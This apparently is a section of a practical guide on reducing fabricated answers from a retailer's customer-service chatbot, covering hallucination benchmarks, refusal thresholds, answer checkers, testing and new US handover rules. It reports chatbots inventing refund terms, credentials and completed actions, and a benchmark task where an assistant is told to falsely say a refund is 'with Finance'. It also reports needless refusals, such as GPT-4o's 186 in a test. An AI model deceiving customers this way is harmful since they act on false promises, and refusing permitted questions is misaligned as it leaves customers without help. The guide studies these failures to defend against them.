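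How a chatbot follows the company's instructions also depends on how the developer trained the model. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave and compares a business using Claude to a fairly trusted employer. The business can give Claude another name and restrict it to certain subjects. But it can't have Claude deny being an AI to a customer who sincerely asks, and Claude should still tell customers what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent for its models, also allows a business to assign a persona but limits how far the business can make the model lie. The Model Spec ranks a wrong answer below no answer, and a confident wrong answer last.

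Both documents favor declining over guessing. They describe what the developers aim for in training, and measurements of the finished models show how far some models still are from that aim.

### What model comparisons can tell a company

For its leaderboard, Vectara asks each model to summarize more than 7,700 texts from fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara's detector scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Refusals don't count as errors, so Vectara also publishes the share of texts that each model summarized.

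Bejgui, who works for the support-software vendor CoSupport AI, reports that on November 24, 2026, the leaderboard listed 117 models with rates from 1.8% to 24.2%. The median was 9.6%, and only one model was below 3%. More capable models don't necessarily have lower rates. When the current version of the leaderboard launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%.

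The rates also depend on the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge to address weaknesses in existing detectors. FaithJudge is a language model that is given examples of hallucinations marked by people, and it judges answers to questions as well as summaries. On its leaderboard, GPT-4o had a rate of 15.85% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.26%, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). Neither leaderboard's figures show a model's rate in general.

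AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when they have no sources to consult. Its main index rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and doesn't penalize "I don't know", as CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026) explains. A score of 0 means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guessed when it couldn't answer a question correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

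These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out the questions a model got right. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the other 20 makes 10 false statements, and its hallucination rate is 50%. A model that answers 50 correctly and guesses wrong on a fifth of the other 50 also makes 10 false statements, but its rate is 20%.

Neither test predicts how often a company's assistant will invent something. In Vectara's test, the model always has the text it needs, while a support assistant often receives passages that lack the answer. In AA-Omniscience, the model has no passages and answers questions about the wider world. How often the retailer's assistant invents facts depends on its documents, its search, its instructions and how many customers ask things that nobody has written down. The two tests are still useful for choosing which models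 to try. A model that rarely guesses without sources may also decline more often when the search finds nothing, though the retailer would have to test this on its own questions.

### Choosing when to decline

A company can also have the system give each draft a confidence score and send only drafts above a threshold, instead of leaving that decision to the model. The score may come from the check on whether the passages are sufficient, from how well several drafts of the same answer agree, or from a separate model that compares the draft with the sources. The score is useful as long as fabricated answers tend to score lower than sound ones, even if it isn't a true probability.

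To choose the threshold, the company runs many real questions through the assistant and has people check every draft. It then ranks the drafts from highest score to lowest and calculates, for each possible cutoff, the share of questions the assistant would have answered and the share of those answers that contained a fabrication. Plotting these two shares gives a curve of error against coverage. If the score is good, the curve stays near zero until close to the end, then rises. The curve is flat if the score is useless, because high-scoring drafts are no better than low-scoring ones.

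Suppose the furniture retailer does this with 10,000 questions. Passing a customer to an employee costs £4. An ordinary fabrication, such as an offer of free collection, costs £40 on average, and one about the safety of a bunk bed costs £2,000. For simplicity, the last two columns each assume that every fabrication is of one kind.

| Threshold | Answered | Declined | Fabrications sent | Total cost at £40 each | Total cost at £2,000 each |
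|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 180 | £11,200 | £364,000 |
| 0.80 | 7,800 | 2,200 | 31 | £10,040 | £70,800 |
| 0.95 | 5,500 | 4,500 | 4 | £18,160 | £26,000 |

For ordinary questions, the middle threshold costs the least. Raising it to 0.95 would prevent 27 fabrications but send 2,300 more customers to employees. For questions about safety, the highest threshold is clearly worth it. The retailer should therefore set a different threshold for each group of subjects.

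The same costs give a rule for a single question. Answering is cheaper than declining if

p < cost of declining / cost of a fabrication

where p is the probability that the draft contains a fabrication. The limit is 4/40, or 10%, for ordinary questions and 4/2,000, or 0.2%, for those about safety. Of the 1,200 drafts that scored between 0.50 and 0.80, 149 were fabricated, which is 12.4% and just over the limit for ordinary questions. Of the 2,300 that scored between 0.80 and 0.95, only 1.2% were.

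The cheapest threshold may still not meet the company's requirement, set out earlier, that the assistant answer at least 75% of questions, with a fabrication in at most 1 of every 1,000 answers. At 0.80, the assistant answers 78% of questions, but four answers in 1,000 contain a fabrication. At 0.95, fewer than one in 1,000 does, but coverage falls to 55%. A threshold in between would have to catch 24 of the 31 fabrications that remain at 0.80 while declining only 300 more questions, which would be hard with any score. Moving the threshold only trades fabrications against unanswered questions, so to meet both limits the retailer has to improve its documents, its search or the score itself.

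### A guarantee for the threshold

A threshold that worked on 10,000 past questions might do worse on the next ones, partly because the company chose it to look good on those 10,000. Conformal methods are a family of statistical techniques that correct for this. One of them, from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), fits the retailer's problem well. It picks the lowest threshold for which

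(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of questions people have reviewed, k is the number of fabrications that would have been sent at that threshold, and α is the highest acceptable rate. The probability that the next customer's question leads to a fabricated answer is then at most α. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next question is itself a failure.

If the limit is 0.1%, the threshold of 0.80 fails, since 32/10,001 is 0.32%. The threshold of 0.95 passes with 5/10,001, or 0.05%. If people had reviewed only 500 questions, no threshold could pass, because even with no fabrications the result would be 1/501, or 0.2%.

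Here α is measured as fabrications per question, including questions the assistant declines, while the retailer's requirement is per answer sent. With coverage of at least 75%, the retailer would need an α of 0.075% to keep fabrications at or below 0.1% of answers.

The guarantee holds for any language model, however good or bad the score, although a poor score leads to a high threshold and many refusals. It requires the reviewers' labels to be right and the reviewed and future questions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probabilities. A new returns policy, a summer sale or an update to the model can break exchangeability, and the company then has to review new questions and set the threshold again.

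The guarantee also holds only on average. The rate can be 0.1% overall but much higher on questions about the company's own guarantees if customers seldom ask them, so a company that wants protection for one subject has to review enough questions about it. The average is also taken over all the sets of questions the company might have drawn for review, so an unusually easy set can produce a threshold that is too low.

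*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the idea to individual claims. Its method removes the claims with the lowest confidence scores until the remaining text meets the chosen level of correctness. It could guarantee that 80% to 90% of outputs were correct while keeping most of the model's text. A company that allows one fabrication in 1,000 answers needs 99.9%, and would have to remove much more of the text.

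### Refusing well and handing over

When the sources don't answer a question, the assistant should write "I can't find anything about that", not "We don't offer that". It should name the missing fact, give whatever the sources support and explain what will happen next. If a customer asks about the deadline for returning a chair, the retailer's assistant could write: "You have 30 days, but I can't find whether they start when you order or when the chair arrives. I've sent your question to our returns team, who will email you by noon tomorrow." It should write that last sentence only if the ticket system has confirmed that it received the question and the noon deadline comes from the team's actual schedule.

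Bejgui recommends handing the conversation to an employee when the assistant finds no source, a check on the draft fails, the customer asks for a person, or the subject involves money, law or safety. Applied strictly, the last rule would send most of a furniture retailer's questions to its staff, since customers mainly ask about prices, deliveries and refunds. Elsewhere Bejgui allows the assistant to answer questions on these subjects if it has a verified quotation, which seems more practical for routine questions. The employee who takes over should receive the whole conversation so that the customer doesn't have to repeat it.

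The employee also needs the authority to solve the problem. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, notes that a customer gains little by getting past a chatbot to a person who can't reverse a charge. Brinsa also cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17% of billing disputes.

New York City may soon regulate such handovers. On October 20, 2026, its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service, including phone menus and chatbots, at any company doing business in the city. Companies would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine. A company that offers no way to reach a person would be presumed to be breaking the rules unless it could show otherwise. Customers would have to be able to ask for a person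 in a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts them in a queue with an estimated wait.

Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, summarizes the proposal as requiring a quick connection to a person. According to Brinsa, the proposal also lets a company with nobody available, or with an unreasonably long queue, offer one of seven alternatives instead, including an email address and a promise to call back within a stated time. A small retailer could therefore comply without staffing a night shift.

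The proposal would also make it a deceptive practice for a company to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably give customers irrelevant or wrong information. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) lists fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Companies would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed. The city held a hearing on November 19, and the comment period runs into December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

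California's governor signed a law on customer service chatbots on September 28, according to GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026), three weeks before the mayor's proposal, which the administration calls the first of its kind in the country. From January 1, 2027, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let customers on their websites request a human agent during business hours. They must then make a "good-faith effort" to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or schedule an appointment within one business day, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislation end of session check in*. Penalties can reach $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

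Many companies judge a chatbot by how many conversations never reach an employee, which gives them a reason to make handovers difficult. Brinsa points out that a customer who gives up after three useless replies improves that figure as much as one who gets her answer. Some vendors' prices have the same flaw. Bejgui's company charges 50 cents for each resolved conversation and counts one as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within 72 hours. New York's proposal would make companies count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations came from customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. That count would miss customers who leave for good. Vendors have begun to adapt. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes.

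A handover can also supply the missing fact. When the returns team tells a customer that her 30 days start on delivery, the owner of the returns page should add this to the page so the assistant can answer the next customer who asks.

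## Checking each answer before the customer sees it

Good documents, a good search and strict instructions make fabrications rarer, but some drafts will still contain them. A company can add a checker, a program that compares each draft with the approved sources and holds back any draft they don't support. Its usefulness depends on its sensitivity, the share of fabrications it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound answers it lets through. Vendors often advertise a single accuracy figure, which can hide low sensitivity or low specificity.

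### The sofa answer, claim by claim

Suppose the furniture retailer's assistant has drafted an answer telling the customer that she can return the made-to-order sofa within 60 days for a full refund and that, as a family business since 1962, the retailer will collect it for free. The customer hasn't seen the draft yet.

A language model first splits the draft into its five claims and rewrites each as a sentence that makes sense on its own, because the checker receives each claim without the conversation. For example, "We collect it free" becomes "The retailer collects this customer's made-to-order sofa free of charge." Without this rewriting, "You can return furniture within 30 days" would pass even as a reply about a made-to-order sofa.

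The program then searches the approved sources again for each claim, which may turn up an exception that the first search missed. It also fetches the customer's order record and, if the answer claims that the assistant has done something, the record of that action.

Next comes the test for entailment, which asks whether anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small model for this job, writes M(D, c) = 1 if document D supports claim c and 0 if it doesn't. With several documents, the result is

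support(c) = max M(Dⱼ, c)

so one supporting document is enough. That is risky for a company with an old returns page in its index, because the old page can approve a claim that the current one contradicts. The formula also rejects some true claims. "The returns policy doesn't cover your velvet sofa" follows from the policy and the order record together, but from neither alone. The paper's remedy is to join such documents and check the claim against the combined text.

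All five claims about the sofa fail, so deleting them would leave nothing to send. The program returns the draft to the model with the failed claims and the relevant passages, and the model writes, "Our returns policy doesn't cover made-to-order furniture, so you can't return your sofa under it." The checker tests this version too, and the customer gets it only if it passes. Otherwise, the assistant declines to answer.

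The retailer should allow only one or two rewrites. Suppose the sources lack the answer, the model invents one every time, and the checker misses 5% of fabrications. A single draft has a 5% chance of reaching the customer. With two rewrites, the chance that a fabrication reaches the customer rises to 14% (1 − 0.95³), if the checker's misses are independent.

Splitting sentences into claims may not make a checker more accurate. In *MiniCheck*, splitting raised GPT-4's score from 75.3% to 75.6%, lowered the best small model's from 74.7% to 73.3%, and multiplied the time and cost by two to four. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing scores 50%. But splitting shows which claim failed, and the model needs that information to repair the draft.

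### Models that read the passages

Small models trained for entailment need the least computing power of any checkers that can handle ordinary prose. The open version of HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's first leaderboard, has 110 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest of the original MiniCheck models has 770 million. Both are far smaller than the models that write the answers.

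MiniCheck's developers used GPT-4 to write training examples with subtle errors. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined, and then a document containing all of these sentences. It then rewrote the document without one of the sentences, which usually left the claim unsupported. Trained on about 14,000 examples of this and a similar kind, plus 21,000 from an existing dataset, the small model scored within a point of GPT-4 on a collection of ten datasets. The 13,000 checks cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

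The alternative is to use a general language model as the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compared both approaches on four datasets of summaries. When judging whole summaries, GPT-4o averaged 77.4% with its best prompt, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck averaged 73.5%, and the open version of HHEM averaged 65.8%.

Detectors scored much lower on hard cases. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries by ten language models and kept passages where popular detectors often disagreed about the summaries. Eleven people, most of them specialists in the subject, then labeled 660 summaries. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of 12 detectors, scored 57.65%, and the others scored between 45% and 56%.

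This is close to guessing, but the researchers deliberately left out the obvious cases, so the figures don't measure how well detectors do on everyday answers. The human labelers also found the task hard. Working alone, they sometimes agreed no more often than they would have by chance, and they reached good agreement only after discussing their differences.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, which shows a judge model nine other labeled summaries of the same article before it judges a new one. On FaithBench summaries, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 84.0% with these examples, averaging sensitivity and specificity, while the best score without them was 68.8%. With the examples, o3-mini flagged 322 of 396 clearly faulty summaries (81% sensitivity) and passed 176 of 203 sound ones (87% specificity).

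FaithJudge needs human labels for every article it covers, which makes it impractical for checking text about new subjects. This is less of a problem for a retailer, whose assistant may answer thousands of questions from the same returns page. Reviewers could mark the errors in some past answers based on that page, and the judge could read those marked answers before each check. The retailer would have to test whether this helps the judge check answers, as it does with summaries.

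### Checkers trained on customer service

A company can also train a checker on its own conversations. Gao and colleagues built one at ByteDance for OlaMind, their customer-service assistant. An early version of the checker sorted answers into sound and hallucinated. General language models reviewed the answers it passed, and the team discarded any where the models disagreed with the checker. People reviewed the answers it flagged. The team added confirmed hallucinations to the training data with a written reason, and added false alarms as difficult examples of sound answers. They then retrained the checker and repeated the process.

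The judge agreed with human experts on 82.6% of 5,000 labeled cases. Gao and colleagues don't break this down into sensitivity and specificity, and accuracy alone is not very informative when fabrications are rare. If 2% of answers contain a fabrication, a program that approves every answer is 98% accurate.

They also used the judge to train the assistant, penalizing answers the judge flagged. After launch, daily human reviews put the assistant's hallucination rate at under 10%. A rate under 10% could still be far above a limit of one in 1,000, so answers still need checking before they are sent, even when training penalizes fabrications.

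Checkers have particular trouble with claims about what an assistant has done or can do. For ToolHACE, published in October 2026, Ivanov and colleagues assembled 48,741 examples of assistants reporting results from other software. They created many of the errors by taking sound examples and changing a value in the software's output so that the answer contradicted it, deleting a field the answer relied on, or adding an offer to do something that no available tool could do. They also collected errors that small models made on their own.

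General models judging whole answers without being shown examples averaged F1 scores of 64 to 66 out of 100. A checker gets a high F1 score only if it finds most of the errors and most of what it flags is actually wrong. Models trained on RAGTruth, an older dataset of errors in retrieval-based answers, averaged 72 at best. A small model trained on ToolHACE itself reached 95.4. On invented actions and abilities alone, the general models scored just under 60 and the model trained on ToolHACE scored 94.8.

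The trained model probably performs worse than its results suggest, because the training and test examples came from the same process. At one stage, 99% of the examples with an invented ability ended with "Would you like...", so a model could have identified them from that phrase alone. Ivanov and colleagues found this pattern and removed it, but subtler ones may remain. A retailer whose assistant issues refunds shouldn't assume that a checker trained on summaries will detect a false claim that a refund was issued.

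### Matching figures, names and links

An ordinary program can check some details without a language model. It can confirm that every price in a draft appears in the price database, every name belongs to a current employee, and every link leads to a page on the company's site. These checks are almost instant, and fluent wording doesn't affect the results.

A match counts for more if the program also checks what the figure refers to. Răduță and colleagues use the example of an invoice total of €1,234.56. Their score gives 0.30 for finding the figure in the source, 0.40 for finding it next to a label such as "Total Due:", and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size. The correct total scores 1.00, but if the model swaps two digits and writes €1,243.56, only the last two checks pass and the score falls to 0.30. Checking the label might have helped at the Toronto car dealership, where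 the chatbot's figure was in the records as the customer's debt, not as the dealer's price.

Matching works badly for prose. Răduță and colleagues tested a simple version, with approximate matching and some arithmetic, on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth. It flagged 84% of the faulty answers but also about 64% of the sound ones, as calculated from their published results. It did best on descriptions written from structured records and much worse on summaries and answers to questions. The retailer should therefore use matching for prices, dates, names and links, and other checkers for the rest.

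### Turning the policy into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a check that treats a company's policy as a set of logical rules. When the check launched for general use, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the figure in June.

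*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the service works. A language model translates the policy into rules such as "if the furniture is made to order, the customer can't return it", and the company's experts can correct them. When a draft answer arrives, several language models independently translate it into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, a program called a solver works out whether the conclusion must follow from the premises and the rules, contradicts the rules, or could be either true or false.

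The method is good at rules that interact. In one example from the paper, a senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot replies that this isn't enough. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 with tax, but she can get in for $35.34 by buying park credit at a discount, even though using credit reduces her senior discount. The solver found this counterexample, while two Claude models acting as judges, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the wrong answer.

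The paper reports 99.4% "soundness", defined as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. The service wrongly approved 10 of 1,689 answers about written policies. A checker that rejected every answer would score 100% by this measure. The service came fairly close to rejecting every answer, approving only 169 of the 1,131 that did follow from the policy. The paper also tested language models as judges on the same answers.

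| Checker | Unsupported answers held back | Supported answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check, three translations must agree | 98.2% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's check, one translation | 95.2% | 28.0% |
| Three judges must agree | 94.6% | 32.4% |
| One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 35.4% |
| The same judge with extended thinking | 91.2% | 55.0% |
| Judge with a FACTS Grounding prompt | 84.8% | 70.6% |

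On this test the service recognized 15% of correct answers, so the advertised accuracy can't mean that it recognizes 99% of them. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 (5.6%) were unsupported. A bank might accept so many rejections for a few high-risk questions. A furniture retailer that must answer 75% of its customers' questions could not check every draft this way unless experts could refine the service's rules enough to raise approvals several-fold.

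Approval also covers only what the rules can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The check may approve this claim if no rule covers whether notes are genuine. The check works only in US English, and it reports findings without blocking anything, so the company's own software has to stop any draft that fails.

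Text matching and logical rules would catch different parts of the sofa answer.

| Claim | Matching figures and names | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|
| She can return the made-to-order sofa | Misses it | Contradicts a rule |
| She has 60 days | No such figure in the policy | Contradicts a rule |
| She will get a full refund | Misses it | No rule proves it |
| Family business since 1962 | No such year in the sources | Outside the rules, so unchecked |
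| Collection is free | Misses it | Contradicts a rule |

A model that reads the passages could catch all five, but it makes mistakes on any kind of claim. This is the main reason to combine checkers of different types.

### Do the misses multiply?

The most explicit case for combining them is HALO (Hallucination-Aware Layered Oversight), the design that Răduță and colleagues published in July 2026 for their company, FlowX.AI. It has six layers:

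1. The model answers from approved documents.
2. Fixed workflows limit what it can do.
3. Several checkers test each output.
4. The system declines when support is weak.
5. It logs every step.
6. It monitors quality over time and tests repairs before adopting them.

Răduță and colleagues argue that one judge isn't enough. A judge that catches 95% of fabrications still misses one in 20, which adds up over many answers. The judge is also a language model, so the plausible wording that led to the first model's error may cause the judge to make the same error. They therefore add checks that don't use a language model, such as comparing figures.

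The HALO paper describes an imaginary insurer whose hallucination rate falls from 0.28 to 0.08 after HALO finds and repairs a fault, and states that these figures are illustrative. The real tests cover only the matching program and the judges, so the paper has no measured result for the whole design.

They also claim that the rate at which fabrications escape is the product of the layers' individual miss rates. Suppose the retailer's assistant writes a million drafts and 20,000 of them (2%) contain a fabrication. A checker that catches 95% of these lets 1,000 through. If a second checker also catches 95% and its misses are independent of the first one's, it stops 950 of those and lets 50 through.

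Independence is a strong assumption, because a fabrication that fools one checker is often the kind that fools another. If the second checker misses half of what the first one missed, 500 fabrications escape, ten times as many. The general formula is

escapes = N · f · m₁ · m₂|₁

where N is the number of drafts, f the share with a fabrication, m₁ the share of fabrications the first checker misses, and m₂|₁ the share of those misses that the second also misses. The second checker's own sensitivity doesn't reveal this last number. It could miss 500 of the first checker's 1,000 misses and 500 of the other 19,000 fabrications, and would still catch 95% overall.

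A rough calculation from An and colleagues' results suggests that multiple checks tend to wrongly approve the same answers. A single judge wrongly approved 35 of 558 unsupported answers. If three judges with that error rate made independent mistakes, they would be expected to unanimously approve fewer than one, but the panel of three unanimously approved 30. Amazon's own check improved more, from 27 wrong approvals with one translation to 10 with three, but independent errors would again have left fewer than one. The three translations rely on the same set of rules, so an error in the rules affects them all.

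Checkers of different types should miss fewer of the same errors, but their results have to be combined well. Răduță and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a random faulty answer as riskier than a random sound one. The matching program did this 64% of the time, and a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5 did it 84.6% of the time. Averaging their scores gave 84.1%, slightly worse than the judge alone. The researchers suggest blocking a draft if either checker objects, which can only reduce the number of faulty answers that reach customers but also blocks more sound ones.

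Not all six layers belong in the multiplication either. A log doesn't stop a fabrication, as the paper acknowledges, and declining to answer depends on the checkers' scores, so it doesn't catch anything they missed. To find out how much a second checker adds, the retailer needs drafts in which people have already marked the fabrications. It can then count how many both checkers miss. This takes a lot of labeling, since a checker that catches 95% would miss only about 20 of 400 fabrications.

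### Delay, expense and blocked answers

Blocked answers are likely to be the biggest drawback. Suppose a checker performs on the retailer's million drafts as FaithJudge did on its hard summaries. It would stop about 16,300 of the 20,000 fabrications and let 3,700 through. It would also block 130,000 of the 980,000 sound drafts. About eight of every nine blocked drafts would be sound, because sound drafts are far more common than fabricated ones.

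At the earlier figures of £4 per handover to an employee and £40 per ordinary fabrication, the retailer would spend about £586,000 on handovers to avoid £651,000 in fabrication costs. The check would barely pay for itself on ordinary questions, though it would clearly be worthwhile for those about safety. If the assistant drafted answers to 85% of questions, blocking would also reduce coverage to about 73%, just below the required 75%. The retailer might do considerably better than this, because everyday answers are probably easier to judge than FaithBench's summaries and some blocked drafts can be corrected and sent.

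The cost of running the checker depends on the number of comparisons it makes. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contained 26 to 41 facts each. Checking every fact against five documents took 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. A support answer with five claims, each checked against three passages, needs 15 comparisons. At the paper's 2024 prices, checking a million such answers would cost about $123,000 with GPT-4 and $280 with the small model. Prices have changed since then, but a small model will remain much cheaper than a large one.

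Checking also makes customers wait. Many chatbots display an answer word by word as the model writes it, but a checker needs the complete draft first. Amazon's service doesn't support word-by-word display. In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 took 18 seconds on average to complete a customer-service reply. A judge that took as long would double the wait, and rewriting the answer would add more.

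The retailer can save time and money by running the matching program first, so that a draft with an invented price never reaches the judge. It can test the remaining claims in parallel. Answers that employees have already approved don't need an entailment check, though the system still has to confirm that it picked the right one. The retailer can then reserve the slowest and strictest checks for drafts about safety, guarantees and qualifications.

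## Testing the assistant before and after launch

A test may find no fabrications because the assistant made none, because nobody asked a question that would provoke one, or because the reviewers overlooked them. The furniture retailer therefore needs to test with awkward questions as well as ordinary ones, and to measure how reliably its reviewers catch fabrications.

### Real questions and planned ones

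The test starts with a random sample of real questions. Before launch, the retailer can take them from past emails and chats with its staff. A program should pick them, because people tend to skip messy messages, such as one with two questions, no punctuation and the wrong product name. The sample should include the messages before each question, because a question like "How much is that?" makes no sense without them. After launch, the questions should come from the assistant's own logs, since customers may write differently to a chatbot.

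A random sample contains each kind of question about as often as customers ask it, so only this part of the test can show how often customers receive fabrications. But if one question in 500 concerns a fitter's qualifications, a sample of 1,000 will include only about two, which is too few for a subject on which a false answer can do serious harm. The court in Hamm expected a company to foresee such questions. The retailer therefore adds planned groups of questions.

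| Group | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Sources can't answer | "Is the glue in this bookcase vegan?" / "Can the driver come before 7 a.m.?" |
| False premise | "Does the free collection run on Sundays?" / "Why did you stop delivering to Belfast?" |
| Similar products or people | "How much weight can the HX-204 bunk bed hold?" (there is also an HX-240) / "Is Mr. Patel a qualified electrician?" (two fitters share the name) |
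| Credentials and history | "Are all your fitters certified?" / "Which generation of the family runs the shop now?" |
| Exceptions to rules | "You built my wardrobe to fit the alcove. Can I return it?" / "My made-to-order sofa arrived with a broken leg. Can I send it back?" |
| Claimed promises | "Your colleague agreed to a full refund. When will I get it?" / "You told me yesterday that collection was free." |
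| Long conversations | After comparing three sofas: "Can I return the second one?" / After ten messages about a bed: "So what do I pay altogether?" |
| Other languages | "Ist die Abholung kostenlos?" (Is collection free?) / "¿Puedo devolver la silla después de cinco semanas?" (Can I return the chair after five weeks?) |

Before the assistant answers a planned question, the person who wrote the question should write down what the approved sources support. Otherwise reviewers may assume a reply is right because it is fluent.

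False premises in test questions have to be plausible. *RefusalBench* (2025) gives ways to write them, such as asking why someone stopped doing something they never did (the Belfast question) or asking about a product that never came out. Questions about completely invented subjects may be too easy. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more likely to decline questions about made-up artworks and research papers than about real but obscure ones. A question about a real but seldom-mentioned sofa is therefore a better test than one about an imaginary sofa.

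Each group also needs questions without false premises for comparison, such as "Does collection run on Sundays?" All the models tested in *IRB* (2026), a method for generating factual tests, struggled to detect false premises. Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-R1 seemed to do better only because they tended to label any question as having one.

The retailer can model its tests for claimed promises on a task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), in which a customer's comment on a support ticket mentions a discount and a full refund that an employee supposedly approved. In another task, the company instructs the assistant to tell customers that a refused refund is "with Finance", although nobody sent it there. An assistant that obeys will deceive the customer, so the retailer should test with the exact prompt it will use, including any lines other departments have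 added.

Native speakers should write the test questions in languages other than English. Cho and colleagues warn that tests translated from English can miss linguistic and cultural nuances. German customers, for example, distinguish a *Garantie*, which a seller or maker gives voluntarily, from *Gewährleistung*, their rights under the law. A translated question about "the guarantee" might not test whether the assistant confuses the two.

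Software can help produce the planned questions. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) describes a program that generates them from a company's existing document index, including questions that take several documents to answer. The program filters its questions, but the filter threw out 10% to 15% of the good ones. The bigger drawback for a retailer is that the program won't produce questions about subjects that nobody has documented.

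### What tests of this kind have found

Models easily recognize an unanswerable question when the documents are plainly about something else. Given five irrelevant documents in the TRIAD study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B recognized more than 99% of such questions, and GPT-5 nano recognized 94%. In the Minecraft study, where the passages were on topic, models declined to answer only a little more than half the time. A furniture shop's passages will nearly always be about furniture, so its chatbot will probably perform more like the models in the Minecraft study.

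*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 666 conversations, some about the websites of banks and telecom companies. Each conversation was meant to include at least two unanswerable questions, and most models did worse on those than on answerable ones. They also did badly on vague questions, because they assumed a plausible meaning instead of asking what the customer meant. The top five search results included only 32% of the relevant banking passages and 39% of the telecom ones, compared with an average of 52% for other subjects. The researchers suspect this was partly because some pages were similar, such as several companies' offers for checking accounts.

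Cho and colleagues field-tested a deployed Korean financial assistant, and people flagged 960 of its 2,265 answers as faulty. Experts inspected some of the flagged answers and found that about half were hallucinations. If the other flagged answers were similar, this suggests that about 21.9% of all the answers were hallucinations. In 29% of the confirmed cases, the assistant had answered a question whose answer wasn't in its documents.

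Cho and colleagues also had two models answer the same 404 test questions. GPT-4o refused needlessly 186 times and answered without sufficient evidence 14 times, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused needlessly 3 times and answered without sufficient evidence 44 times. A test with only unanswerable questions would have favored GPT-4o and hidden its main weakness, needless refusals.

In the ByteDance test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 16.5% of 1,000 cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 20.1%. In another 1,000 cases about serious business risks, such as admitting liability or promising too much, GPT-5.2 failed in 40.6% and Gemini 3 Pro in 32.7%. The researchers drew the cases from past conversations with potential safety problems, so these rates are for difficult questions.

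The closest evidence on questions with false premises comes from law. Das and colleagues asked AI systems how companies must submit their assessments to a public registry under European data protection law, which has no such requirement. Many systems answered as if the requirement existed.

Some shopping tests barely cover this problem. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) ran eight models through 160 trials each with simulated customers. In 150 of these trials, customers wanted only products that the shop had in stock, and the other 10 tested refusals. The paper's method of checking claims is still worth copying. A program compares prices and stock with the catalog, and claimed actions with the log of what the assistant did. A language model judges product descriptions. Two of the models made errors about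 numbers equally often, but one made four times as many unsupported claims about products as the other, a difference that a single score could have hidden.

### Conversations that go on

Customers often ask several questions in a row. HalluHard, a test designed by Fan and colleagues, covers this kind of conversation. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. A language model playing the user reads each conversation and writes two follow-up questions, so the tested model answers three times. The tested model has to cite a source for every factual statement. A judging program then looks up the sources, reads them in full where it can and checks whether they exist and support the claims. For programming, it checks whole answers for software packages and functions that don't exist.

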